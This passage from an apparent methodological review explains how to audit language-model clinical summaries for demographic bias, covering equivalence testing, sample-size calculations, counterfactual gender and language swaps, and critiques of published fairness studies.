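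One proposed solution, by Kearns and colleagues, multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population before comparing it to a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. Suppose the limit is 0.01, and a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, so the model passes. If the auditor collected more records from that group, so that it made up 2% of the data, the weighted gap would be 0.014 and the same model would fail. An auditor who wants a model to pass therefore has a reason not to collect more records from small groups.

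*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead uses Bayesian estimates for small groups, where the usual standard error formula is unreliable. If an auditor finds no omissions in five summaries, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though five summaries are too few to show that the model never omits anything. A simple Bayesian estimate, which starts by treating all omission rates as equally likely, gives a range from about 0% to 46%. This range reflects the uncertainty better, but it is too wide to be of much use to a hospital.

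### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equality

A p-value above 0.05 means the data are compatible with a gap of zero, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading such a result as "no difference" one of the most common misinterpretations in science.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, make this mistake about UniRG-CXR, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They made 12 comparisons of its scores between groups defined by sex, age and race, found no significant differences, and concluded that the model's performance was equitable. But on their main measure, where higher is better, reports scored 1.13 for white women and 0.92 for non-white women, compared with 1.03 for white men and 1.04 for non-white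 men. A comparison by sex alone would not have shown the gap between white and non-white women, because the scores were 1.01 for women and 1.02 for men.

The p-values are given only as 0.05 or more, but that is enough to estimate the uncertainty roughly. The 95% interval around the gap of 0.22 must include zero, and because the test assumes a symmetrical distribution, it must also reach at least 0.44. The data therefore fit a gap of 0.44, nearly half of the non-white women's score, just as well as they fit no gap.

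The test set contained only 200 X-ray studies, an average of 50 for each combination of sex and race. On a different dataset of 11,815 studies, Liu and colleagues found that UniRG-CXR beat a rival model by 0.21 points (p < 0.0001), which they count as a real improvement. Comparing two models on the same X-rays is easier than comparing two groups of patients, but a difference that matters between models should also matter between groups of women. The gap between white and non-white women could still be due to chance, especially as it is the largest of 12.

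Thakkar and colleagues were more careful and described their analysis as exploratory. Their largest model performed about equally well across racial groups, but the surgical test set included only one Asian patient and two Black patients. With one patient, nobody can separate the effect of ethnicity from everything else about that person, and more notes from the same patient would not help. A sample this small can't prove bias either. One of the smaller models scored 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients, but that difference could easily be due to which patients happened to be in the sample.

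### Testing for equivalence

To show that two groups get equally good summaries, the auditor has to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a gap large enough to matter, and the data have to rule it out. The auditor first sets a margin δ, the largest gap that would be acceptable. The standard method, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists, then tests separately whether the true gap could be as high as +δ or as low as −δ. At the 5% level, the groups count as equivalent if

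(δ − gap) / SE > 1.645 and (gap + δ) / SE > 1.645

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and the omission rates are 47% and 48%. With 200 summaries per group, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −7.2 to +9.2 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 per group, it runs from −2.7 to +4.7, and the groups are equivalent within the margin. With 20,000 per group, the one-point gap would be statistically significant but still too small to matter by the auditor's standard.

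Himmelreich and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a minimum standard for every group. Their "optimist" assumes that a model meets the standard until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" assumes that it doesn't. Suppose a hospital wants at least 70% of summaries in each group to be free of omissions, and has 30 summaries for older Black women. If 18 (60%) are free of omissions, the optimist passes the model because the upper end of the interval is 75%. With 24 (80%), the pessimist fails it because the lower end is 68%. A supplier therefore has a reason to test more patients under the pessimist's rule, but as few as possible under the optimist's.

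In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to test software that helps American insurers decide whether to cover a treatment. Their company, Anterior, sells the software. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the 95% interval for the difference was −1.7 to +0.7 points, well inside the margin. Only 920 cases recorded the patient's race. The interval for race was −4.8 to +3.7 points, but it crossed the margin after they adjusted for the insurer's guidelines and other patient characteristics, and they rightly called the result inconclusive.

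The margin is the weak point, because when error rates are around 6%, a margin of 5 points would accept a true rate of 10% for one group and 6% for another. With a margin of 1 point, even the comparison by sex would have been inconclusive. Anterior describes 5 points as the smallest difference that matters in this kind of work, but it chose that figure itself and, as a supplier, has an interest in a wide margin.

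The hospital should set the margin for clinical summaries before anyone sees the results, working with patients from the groups concerned and clinicians who know which omissions are dangerous. Experience from drug and treatment trials suggests that patients will be left out unless someone insists on including them. *How do we know a treatment is good enough?* (Attard, Totton and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers about 41 trials designed to show that a new treatment was no worse than an existing one. The researchers had sought opinions on the margin in 24 of these trials, but had asked patients in only four. Margins also vary widely, from 0.4% to 19% in a review of 67 such trials that counted deaths, cited in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*

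Patients and clinicians may find it easier to discuss numbers of people than percentage points. If a hospital writes 1,000 summaries a month for Cantonese speakers, a margin of 5 percentage points allows 50 more of those summaries to have an omission than if the patients spoke English. The acceptable number may be higher for omitting an old vaccination than for omitting a drug allergy, so the hospital might need more than one margin.

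### How many summaries an audit needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size. Auditors commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. For two error rates, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the number needed in each group as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

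The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For omission rates of 47% and 52%, the steps are

(1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84

0.47 × 0.53 + 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.4987

(0.52 − 0.47)² = 0.0025

n = 7.84 × 0.4987 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The audit therefore needs about 3,120 summaries in total. Rating each summary once would take about 570 hours at 11 minutes per summary, the median time for the junior physicians who tested the PDSQI-9. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take only about 390 summaries per group, because doubling the gap cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter.

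Using a model as the judge would save the physicians' time but require many more summaries. The more sensitive of the fact-checking methods that Fox and colleagues tested would measure true rates of 47% and 52% as 20.6% and 22.2%. With that smaller gap, the same formula gives about 11,200 summaries per group. With perfect scoring but a Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons, it would give about 2,740 per group.

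Showing equivalence takes even more summaries. With a margin of 5 points, the auditor needs about 1,710 per group if the true gap is zero and about 3,400 if it is 2 points. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises the number needed at a true gap of zero to about 6,800. This makes a wide margin tempting, and in the survey by Attard and colleagues, whether the sample size was feasible had influenced the choice of margin in 18 of the 41 trials.

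A counterfactual test needs far fewer records, because it compares two summaries of the same record and the difficulty of the record cancels out. Only the pairs that disagree, with an omission in one summary but not in the other, provide information about the gap. Suppose that 10% of pairs disagree. For a 5-point gap, 7.5% must have an omission only in the Cantonese speaker's version and 2.5% only in the English speaker's. The formula for McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, appears in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. With D for the share of pairs that disagree and G for the gap, it is

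pairs = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − G²)]² / G²

The steps are

1.96 × √0.10 = 0.620

0.84 × √(0.10 − 0.0025) = 0.262

pairs = (0.620 + 0.262)² / 0.0025 ≈ 310

About 31 of these pairs would disagree, roughly 23 in one direction and 8 in the other.

The advantage of pairing depends on the two summaries being alike in most respects. If the model's output varies a lot from run to run, more pairs will disagree by chance. At 30% disagreement, the test needs about 940 pairs. If omissions in the two versions were unrelated, about half of the pairs would disagree and the test would need about 1,570 pairs. An unpaired test needs about the same number of summaries in each group.

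An observational comparison can't pair summaries in this way, which becomes a serious problem when a group is small. Suppose Cantonese speakers make up 2% of a hospital's patients and the auditor draws 2,000 summaries at random. About 40 will belong to Cantonese speakers, so the audit will have only about a 10% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The gap would have to be about 22 points for the audit to have 80% power.

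To detect 5 points with a random sample, the auditor would need about 40,000 summaries, 800 of them for Cantonese speakers. The 800 is lower than 1,560 because the comparison group is so large. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing* gives a version of the formula for unequal groups, which divides the larger group's part by k, the ratio of the group sizes. Here k is 98/2 = 49:

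n = 7.84 × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 49) / 0.0025 ≈ 800

Scoring 40,000 summaries would be wasteful. The auditor could instead select Cantonese speakers specifically and score 1,560 summaries from each group, or about 1,040 from Cantonese speakers and three times as many from English speakers. However many English speakers are included, the test would still need at least about 780 Cantonese speakers. A hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year, only 200 of them Cantonese speakers, would need about four years to reach 780, and longer if its records mislabel some patients' language. It could reach that number sooner by pooling summaries with other hospitals that use the same software.

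## Changing only the patient's demographic details and comparing the summaries

A hospital with few Cantonese-speaking patients can test how a model responds to the words "Cantonese-speaking" by adding them to any patient's record. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that nobody can observe how a real patient would have fared as a member of another group, but testers can give a model both versions of the same case.

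### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote their definition for software that makes predictions, such as how likely a driver is to have an accident. They call a prediction fair to an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

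The equation must hold for every prediction y and every other group a′. A is the protected attribute, such as sex, X is the other information recorded about the person, and Ŷ is the prediction. U covers unrecorded background factors that A does not influence. The left side describes the person's actual situation. For the right side, the analyst infers U from the person's data, changes A from a to a′, and works out how the rest of the data, and then the prediction, would have turned out.

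Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A driver from that group who bought a red car might have bought a blue one, and paid less, if he had belonged to another group. The price is therefore unfair to him, even though the insurer did not use his race to set it.

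A test on clinical text is usually narrower and changes only the words that state the attribute. The invented patient who stopped apixaban after her stools turned black had a poorer record because she spoke little English. A model that copies "non-compliant" into her summary is therefore unfair by Kusner's definition, but it would pass a swap test, which measures only how the model responds to the demographic words.

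*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that anyone who applies the original definition also has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. For this woman, that means deciding whether an English-speaking version of her would have had the same job, diet and illnesses. Changing as few words as possible avoids that decision, but it can produce a patient who is unlikely to exist in real life.

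Applied strictly to summaries, the definition would require every possible summary s to be equally likely for both versions of a record, r_A and r_B:

P(s | r_A) = P(s | r_B)

A gender swap could never meet this condition, because the summaries should use different pronouns, and many other differences would be harmless. Testers therefore compare a score m, such as the share of important facts that a summary omits. For n records,

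gap = (1/n) × Σ [ m̄(r_B) − m̄(r_A) ]

where m̄ is the average score over repeated summaries of the same version, and Σ adds up the differences for all the records. This is a much weaker standard. The gap can be zero even if the model does worse for women on some records, as long as it does better for them on others.

### Making and checking the pairs

The records should resemble those the software will summarise in practice, but testers have to remove any that would make no sense after the swap. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested how models rate the urgency of emergency cases, using short case descriptions built from a Boston hospital's records. They excluded obstetric visits and left another 22 of their 9,368 cases unpaired because those cases involved pregnancy or organs that only one sex has. Such exclusions are unavoidable, but they mean that a hospital can't use a gender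 swap to test the summaries its maternity ward uses.

Find-and-replace produces errors when swapping a patient's gender, because "her" can become either "his" or "him". *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used a language model for the swaps, with instructions that cover pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", the online shorthand "28F", and nouns such as "wife" and "mother". Applied literally, these instructions also change the gender of the patient's relatives. Changing a husband to a wife keeps the couple heterosexual, but changing the mother who came to the appointment to a father alters a detail unrelated to the patient's gender. Testers need to decide how to handle such cases before they start.

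A model that makes the swaps may also tidy up the prose or drop a detail. Testers can check for this by replacing every gendered word in both versions with the same placeholder, which should make the two texts identical. A clinician can then read a sample of the pairs to look for patients who have become implausible, such as a man who takes the contraceptive pill.

If a record includes a name, the name has to change too, and names also suggest ethnicity, age and social class. The Boston records contained no names, so Young and Matthews added first names typical of the patient's gender and race, then changed the name and gender together. To separate the effects of name and gender, they also ran one version in which a patient named Keisha kept her name but became male, and another in which she stayed female but was renamed Aaliyah, another name from their pool for Black women.

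### Differences that appear without a swap

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two summaries of the same record will differ. If a model mentions the black stools in 80% of its summaries of one record, two of those summaries will disagree about the stools 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even without a swap. Testers can measure this noise floor by having the model summarise each unchanged record several times and scoring the differences as they do for swapped pairs.

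Some testers instead switch the randomness off, so that the model always picks the most probable token. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does this and attributes the remaining differences to the changed words. However, models can still vary slightly from run to run at this setting. Young and Matthews, who also used it, checked for this variation by giving Gemini 3 Flash the same 500 cases twice. The urgency rating changed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs, or 0.4%.

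Swapping name and gender changed the rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, but some of their other results suggest much of this was noise. They repeated the test with the name, age and gender removed, which should have made the two versions of each case identical. Gemini's ratings then differed in only 0.5% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1's still differed in 11.9%, almost the same as the 12.0% with gender included, and Nemotron 3 Super's rate rose from 43.8% to 63.5%. Young and Matthews had rerun unchanged cases only on Gemini, apparently the steadiest of the five.

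The direction of the changes is better evidence. For DeepSeek, the results were as follows:

| What differed between the two versions | Share of pairs with different ratings | Times the woman was rated less urgent for each time the man was |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | Does not compare genders |
| Nothing (name, age and gender removed) | 11.9% | 1.00 |

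Random changes in the ratings should favour women about as often as men, and they did when the model could not see the gender. When both name and gender changed, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2 of every 100 pairs and the man as less urgent in about 3.8. The net difference of 4.4 points looks like a real bias, but it is much smaller than the 12% of pairs in which the ratings differed. Changing the gender alone produced part of this bias, and changing the name to match increased it.

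Gemini also rated women as less urgent than men more often than the reverse, by a ratio of 1.34 to 1, but only when the name and gender changed together. This contrast with DeepSeek is less certain because the separate swaps for Gemini ran on a different hosting service from the main test. Each separate swap changed 18% to 19% of the ratings, compared with 11.7% for the combined swap, and the different service may explain many of those changes.

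*MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the pronouns in patient descriptions and measured how similar in meaning GPT-4.1's explanations were. A low similarity score would show that the explanations had changed, but not which patient had received the worse one. A test of summaries should therefore measure which version is worse, as well as how often the versions differ.

Even a difference much larger than the model's run-to-run variation may have little to do with gender, because every swap also changes the wording, and harmless changes of wording can alter a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing each swap with a paraphrase that changes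 the same share of the tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier test of gender and writing style, 14 of 24 effects exceeded run-to-run variation, but 12 of those 14 were not clearly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

That comparison can also hide a real bias. The reanalysis had only 100 cases, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may change the meaning, which makes real effects harder to detect. A model could also react strongly to any change of wording, in no consistent direction, and still treat women worse on average. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked a Qwen3 model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female consistently shifted the probabilities towards "nurse", although the swap changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Testers could score the summaries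 of a paraphrased and a swapped version of each record, then compare the average change in score from each.

They also have to decide how many summaries to make of each version. If the omission rate for one record varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the model summarises each version K times, the random error in that record's difference is

√(2σ² / K)

If the score for the same version of a record varies between runs with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 percentage points, the difference between two versions of that record has a standard error of about 14 points with one run per version and 6 points with five. Averaging over 300 records with one run per version reduces this error to 0.8 points. Using 60 records with five runs per version gives the same error, and both designs need 600 summaries. Using 300 records is usually better because the bias may vary between records,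 but testers still need to repeat some of them to estimate σ.

### Gender swaps in London care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from the records of a London local authority. Of 3,046 people, 2,030 had a description of at least 200 words. Rickman removed duplicates, descriptions that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, and descriptions of more than 500 words, which needed more memory than the computer's graphics card had.

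Meta's Llama 3 first reproduced each text with the spelling and punctuation corrected, then wrote the gender-swapped version. Rickman dropped any pair whose two versions differed in the number or length of their sentences, not counting gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The people described were 82.5 years old on average.

Four models then summarised both versions: BART and T5, from 2019, and small versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024. Each model used six length settings, from 50 tokens to no limit, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

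Rickman first measured how positive the summaries were. Of three candidate scorers, one based on a model called DistilBERT gave different scores to source texts that were identical except for gender, so Rickman excluded it and used the other two, SiEBERT and Regard. A regression then estimated the effect of gender for each model:

sentiment = baseline + model + gender + (model × gender) + length limit + record + random error

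The "model × gender" term lets the effect of gender differ between models, and the "record" term accounts for some people's circumstances being bleaker than others'. Gemma's summaries were more positive for women than for men, by 0.042 on SiEBERT and 0.007 on Regard, both scored from 0 to 1. T5's were slightly more positive for men, BART's were more positive for women on one measure and for men on the other, and Llama 3's did not differ significantly by gender.

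These scores are hard to interpret because the SiEBERT and Regard ratings were barely correlated (0.09), and because a summary can be more positive because it leaves out an illness. Rickman therefore also counted words in the summaries. He used Llama 3 and Gemma to find terms on four themes in the source texts, then edited the resulting lists by hand. Both versions of each record contained the same terms, so without bias the totals for women and men should have been about equal.

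| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's first three differences were statistically significant, but none of Llama 3's differences were. BART used significantly more subjective terms for men (6,684) than for women (6,323), and T5 showed no significant difference on any theme.

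Gemma used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. It often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes", but more often began a man's summary by describing him directly. It also used "despite" more for women (753 times against 478), often in sentences about how well a woman was managing despite her impairments. It used "unable" (373 against 276), "complex" (167 against 105) and "disabled" (18 against 1) more for men. In Llama 3's summaries, no word's frequency differed significantly between women and men.

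The paired summaries show how such differences could matter. In one pair, the man's summary mentioned a hospital admission after a fall and treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". In another, the man's summary described a complex medical history, "no care package and poor mobility", while the woman's, generated from an otherwise identical record, described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". BART added a sentence about "unwise decisions" to one woman's summary but not to the man's.

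Rickman tested whether the models were adding illnesses for men or leaving them out for women by checking each summary for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in its source. The 29,616 summaries contained only 18 such cases, 11 of them for women. The differences in Gemma's summaries were therefore mostly omissions.

### How large and how reliable Gemma's differences were

Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, with an average of 4.07 physical-health terms for men and 3.89 for women, or one extra term for men in every five or six summaries. The count doesn't show whether the term missing from a woman's summary was "arthritis" or "delirium", or whether the man's summary just mentioned the same illness twice.

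Some of the gap may come from Gemma's opening phrases. "The text describes Mrs. Smith's current situation and her healthcare needs" takes up roughly a quarter of a 50-token summary and names no illness. Telling Gemma not to mention the text might therefore leave more room for women's illnesses, though Rickman did not test this.

Rickman compared the themes with a chi-squared test, which treats every word as an independent observation. They are not independent, because all six summaries of a record describe the same illnesses, and a summary that mentions dementia once may well mention it again. For physical health the test statistic is about 15.4, and anything above 3.84 counts as significant before any correction for multiple tests. If clustering made the true variance more than four times as large as the test assumes, the result would no longer be significant. Pairing, however, reduces the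 variance by cancelling out differences between records. The simplest solution would be to calculate one difference for each of the 617 records and test those.

Rickman tested individual words more strictly, by also requiring them to pass a regression that allowed for differences between records. Even so, the 18 uses of "disabled" for men could come from as few as three people, if each person's six summaries all used the word once. Such clustering can't plausibly explain the result for "text", which has a chi-squared statistic of about 690.

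Llama 3 was one of the models tested, even though it had also written the swapped texts and helped to compile the word lists. It may have summarised prose in its own style more consistently than Gemma did. But both versions of each record had passed through Llama 3, so this alone would not make it treat men and women equally.

Traces of the editing are a more specific problem. Let g be the effect of the patient being male, and e the effect of a text being the swapped version. The difference between the male and female summaries is then g + e for records originally about women and g − e for records originally about men. In Rickman's sample the average is

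[361 × (g + e) + 256 × (g − e)] / 617 = g + 0.17e

Because the sample includes both kinds of record, only about a sixth of any editing effect ends up in the result. Giving the two kinds equal weight would remove the editing effect entirely, and using a different model for the swaps would address the concern about Llama 3's style.

Rickman left the models' randomness at its default setting and ran each version only once at each length, so the study doesn't directly measure how much summaries of the same record vary by chance. This matters most for the paired examples, because Gemma might also write "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" in one summary of a man's record and "health complications" in another of the same record. The overall pattern is more convincing, because Rickman found it again in about 400 synthetic case notes, where Gemma mentioned health more often for men and used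 the word "text" more often for women.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences in the synthetic notes either. If we treat the words as independent, its 95% confidence interval in the real records runs from about 2.9% fewer to 1.8% more physical-health terms for men, which would rule out a gap as large as Gemma's 4.7%. The study is good evidence that this version of Gemma wrote less directly about women, but weaker evidence that it left out facts a care worker would need. Rickman did not test whether the summaries would change care decisions.

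### Oracle's audit of notes from consultations

Oracle, which sells health-record software and so has a commercial interest in the results, has audited notes that language models write from consultation dialogues. The audit used two sets of dialogues, one of 93 and one of 47. The testers inserted stereotyped or hostile remarks, labelled the patients by age, gender and race, and had three models write the notes. A model judge scored the notes, and the testers measured agreement with human scribes. *Benchmark to Audit LLM Generated Clinical Notes for Disparities*, a 2024 workshop paper, appears to be an earlier version of this work.

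Adding such remarks tests how a model handles prejudice already in the source text, which Rickman's design could not do. But it also makes scoring harder, because a note might repeat a hostile remark, soften it or leave it out, and it isn't obvious which is best. The record should probably include a patient's threat to a nurse, but usually not a stereotype about the patient. The remarks also need to be the same for every label. If each group gets its own stereotype, a difference between the notes could come from the remark or from the label.

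The audit had seven race labels but two gender labels, so the gap between the highest and lowest average scores tends to be larger for race even if the models ignore both. Suppose each label's average score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The expected gap is then 1.1 points for two labels and 2.7 points for seven. A gap for race more than twice the gap for gender would therefore not be evidence that the models respond more strongly to race.

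To make the comparison fair, testers can average the differences between all pairs of labels. Chance alone would produce an average of about 1.1 points in both cases. Testers can also shuffle the labels within each dialogue many times and check how often the shuffled scores have a range as large as that of the real scores.

The samples are also small for detecting rare errors. Suppose that in about five of the 47 dialogues (10%), the note for one label has an omission that the note for the other doesn't. Even if all five omissions were in the same group's notes, the p-value would be 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.06, just short of significance. Adding more labels would not solve this, because the notes would still be based on the same 47 dialogues.

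### Newer models

Rickman and Oracle tested models that have all since been superseded, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of either test on the models of 2026. Related work suggests that the problem persists. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all changed some of their advice on dental X-rays when the prompt included demographic details. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found race and gender problems in summaries of life-story interviews, and larger models did not necessarily fix them.

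Neither result shows how a current model would summarise a care record. Rickman's results apply only to the versions tested, so they don't show that a new version of Gemma is biased or that a new version of Llama is fair. A supplier's prompt could also change the result, for example by telling the model how to begin a summary. A hospital would need to test the product it uses and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or the prompt.

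### What a swap cannot detect

Both versions come from the same record, so a swap test misses any problem that comes from real differences between patients. For example, if a model summarised sickle cell disease badly, Black patients would get worse summaries on average because the disease is more common among them. Changing "Black" to "white" in the same record would not reveal this gap. The test would also miss a gap caused by a model summarising long records badly, if one group's records tended to be longer.

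A swap also leaves other cues in place. Rickman's patients were mostly in their seventies or older, and few men of that generation were midwives and few women were miners. If the swapped text describes "Mr Smith, a retired midwife", the model may respond partly as if the patient were still a woman, and the test would then understate the bias. The model may also respond to the unusual combination. Race is even harder to swap, because a model may be able to infer it from notes that never state it, and changing a single label or first name captures only a small part of how race appears in a real record.

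Some attributes cannot be changed without altering the clinical picture or making the record inconsistent. A patient's disability is usually part of the clinical content, so removing it changes what the summary should include. Changing a patient's age from 82 to 40 would leave mentions of a pension, grandchildren and perhaps a care home that no longer fit, and the same symptoms could point to different illnesses.

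Changing the patient's language causes a similar problem. If testers replace "Cantonese-speaking" with "English-speaking" in the invented patient's record, the daughter has no reason to interpret. If they also delete the daughter, the record loses a clinically useful warning that the history may be incomplete. Testers could add "Cantonese-speaking" to the record of someone who needs no interpreter, but that would not show how well the model summarises a history that reached the doctor through a relative. To test that, they need records of patients who really had an interpreter.

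## Comparing summaries of real patients from different groups

An observational comparison uses the records of real patients, including those who needed an interpreter. The auditor chooses records with demographic fields, has the model summarise them, scores the summaries and compares the groups' scores.

The choice of records affects the result. Bhosale and colleagues excluded X-ray cases with missing demographic details and any that mentioned an earlier visit. A hospital that did the same might exclude many of its hardest cases from the test. Staff may not have asked about ethnicity or language when a patient arrived unconscious, and the records of people with long-term illnesses are more likely to mention earlier visits.

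### The 2025 study of medical text generation

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of this kind. They trained and tested models on three tasks, only one of which was summarising patient text.

| Task | Input | Output | Models | Summarises patient text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report generation | Chest X-ray | Radiology report | R2Gen | No |
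| Report summarisation | Radiologist's findings | Short conclusion, called the impression | BART-large | Yes |
| Paper summarisation | Medical research paper | Abstract | BART-base, Llama 2 13B | No |

The X-rays and reports came from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from the emergency department of a Boston hospital, which included patients' self-reported race and sex. The training data had 102,238 cases and the test data had 1,341. For the third task, Chen and colleagues grouped papers by subject, such as older people or animals. Llama 2 was the only large language model they tested, and they tested it only on these papers. Its scores differed significantly between groups, but summarizing papers about older people is different from summarizing older people's medical records. The evidence on patient text therefore comes from BART, a 2019 model, performing a much smaller task than summarizing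 a whole hospital stay.

They scored the X-ray texts against what the radiologist had written in two ways. ROUGE measured word overlap, and CheXpert, an automatic labeller, looked for 14 labels such as pneumonia, fracture and "no finding". Recall is the share of the radiologist's observations that the model's text also contains, so a missed pneumonia lowers it. Precision is the share of the model's observations that the radiologist also made, and F1 combines the two.

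The measures agreed about sex but disagreed about race and age:

| | Group with higher ROUGE scores | Group with higher CheXpert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Women |
| Race | Black patients | White patients |
| Age | Under 65 | 65 and over |

The ROUGE differences were significant in both X-ray tasks, and the CheXpert pattern held in 15 of 18 comparisons. An auditor using only ROUGE would conclude that the models served Black patients better than white patients, while one using only CheXpert would usually conclude the opposite. The CheXpert result deserves more weight because a missed pneumonia matters more to the next clinician than a different choice of words.

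Chen and colleagues also compared intersecting groups and found significant differences in 16 of 18 comparisons. On CheXpert, the gap between Black men and white women was larger than the gap by race or by sex alone. They describe this as compounded bias, but adding the separate race and sex gaps would produce the same result. If women scored 2 points higher than men, and white patients 3 points higher than Black patients, white women would score 5 points higher than Black men. The researchers would have to find a gap larger than the sum to show that the two disadvantages make each other worse.

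They call their indicator of unfairness the metric-aware fairness difference, or MFD, and define it in two ways. The first is the usual gap between the best and worst groups, calculated separately for each metric. The second is a formula:

MFD = (1/n) × Σ |m₁(i) − m₂(i)|

Here m₁(i) is the score of the i-th case in one group and m₂(i) is the score of the i-th case in the other. These cases belong to different patients, so pairing them is arbitrary. Suppose that half of the summaries in each group score 20 and the other half score 40. Both groups have a mean of 30, but if we pair their cases at random, the average absolute difference is 10. The first definition is the one to use because this formula, taken literally, mostly measures how much scores vary from patient to patient, and a model could appear fairer just because its scores became more uniform.

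As a remedy, Chen and colleagues trained the models only on the cases in each batch that the models handled worst. They chose these cases by how poorly a model predicted the reference text and how poorly it ranked better and worse candidate texts. This reduced the MFD by an average of 35% on the X-ray tasks and typically changed overall accuracy by no more than 2%.

They also looked for the causes of the gaps. Cases with longer references tended to have lower ROUGE scores (correlation −0.21), and cases with more positive findings tended to have higher CheXpert scores (0.26). Older patients had slightly longer texts than younger ones (62.9 words against 60.2) and slightly more findings (5.13 against 5.01), which fits their lower ROUGE and higher CheXpert scores.

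But such small differences in length can't explain much. If text length has a standard deviation of 20 words, older patients' texts are about 0.13 standard deviations longer. With a correlation of −0.21 between length and ROUGE score, that would lower their scores by about 0.03 standard deviations. In a test set of 1,341 cases, split roughly in half, a gap has to be about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant, so length would explain at most about a quarter of the age gap.

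The number of training cases is a third possible cause. Chen and colleagues added male cases until they matched the number of female cases, and the gap persisted. However, the training data already contained 50,273 male and 51,965 female cases, so this increased the male cases by only about 3%. Race is a better test because the imbalance was larger. Black patients had less than a third as many training cases as white patients, yet their ROUGE scores were higher.

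### Later studies

Few later studies compare the quality of summaries of real records across patient groups. Ekstrom notes that most evaluations of scribes have mainly covered English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. Even researchers who have demographic data may not use it to compare groups.

Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, had GPT-4 draft summaries for 52 admissions to a group of London hospitals. They knew each patient's sex and ethnicity, but tested only whether doctors' willingness to sign the summaries varied with length of stay and type of admission. They could have learned very little from comparing ethnic groups anyway, because the sample included six Black patients and fewer than five Asian patients.

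They did ask the doctors whether individual summaries showed sociodemographic bias, and the answers for the nine test cases were favourable. A doctor judging one summary at a time could notice an offensive phrase, but not a tendency to omit more facts for one group, because a single omission, such as a missing drug allergy, looks the same whoever the patient is.

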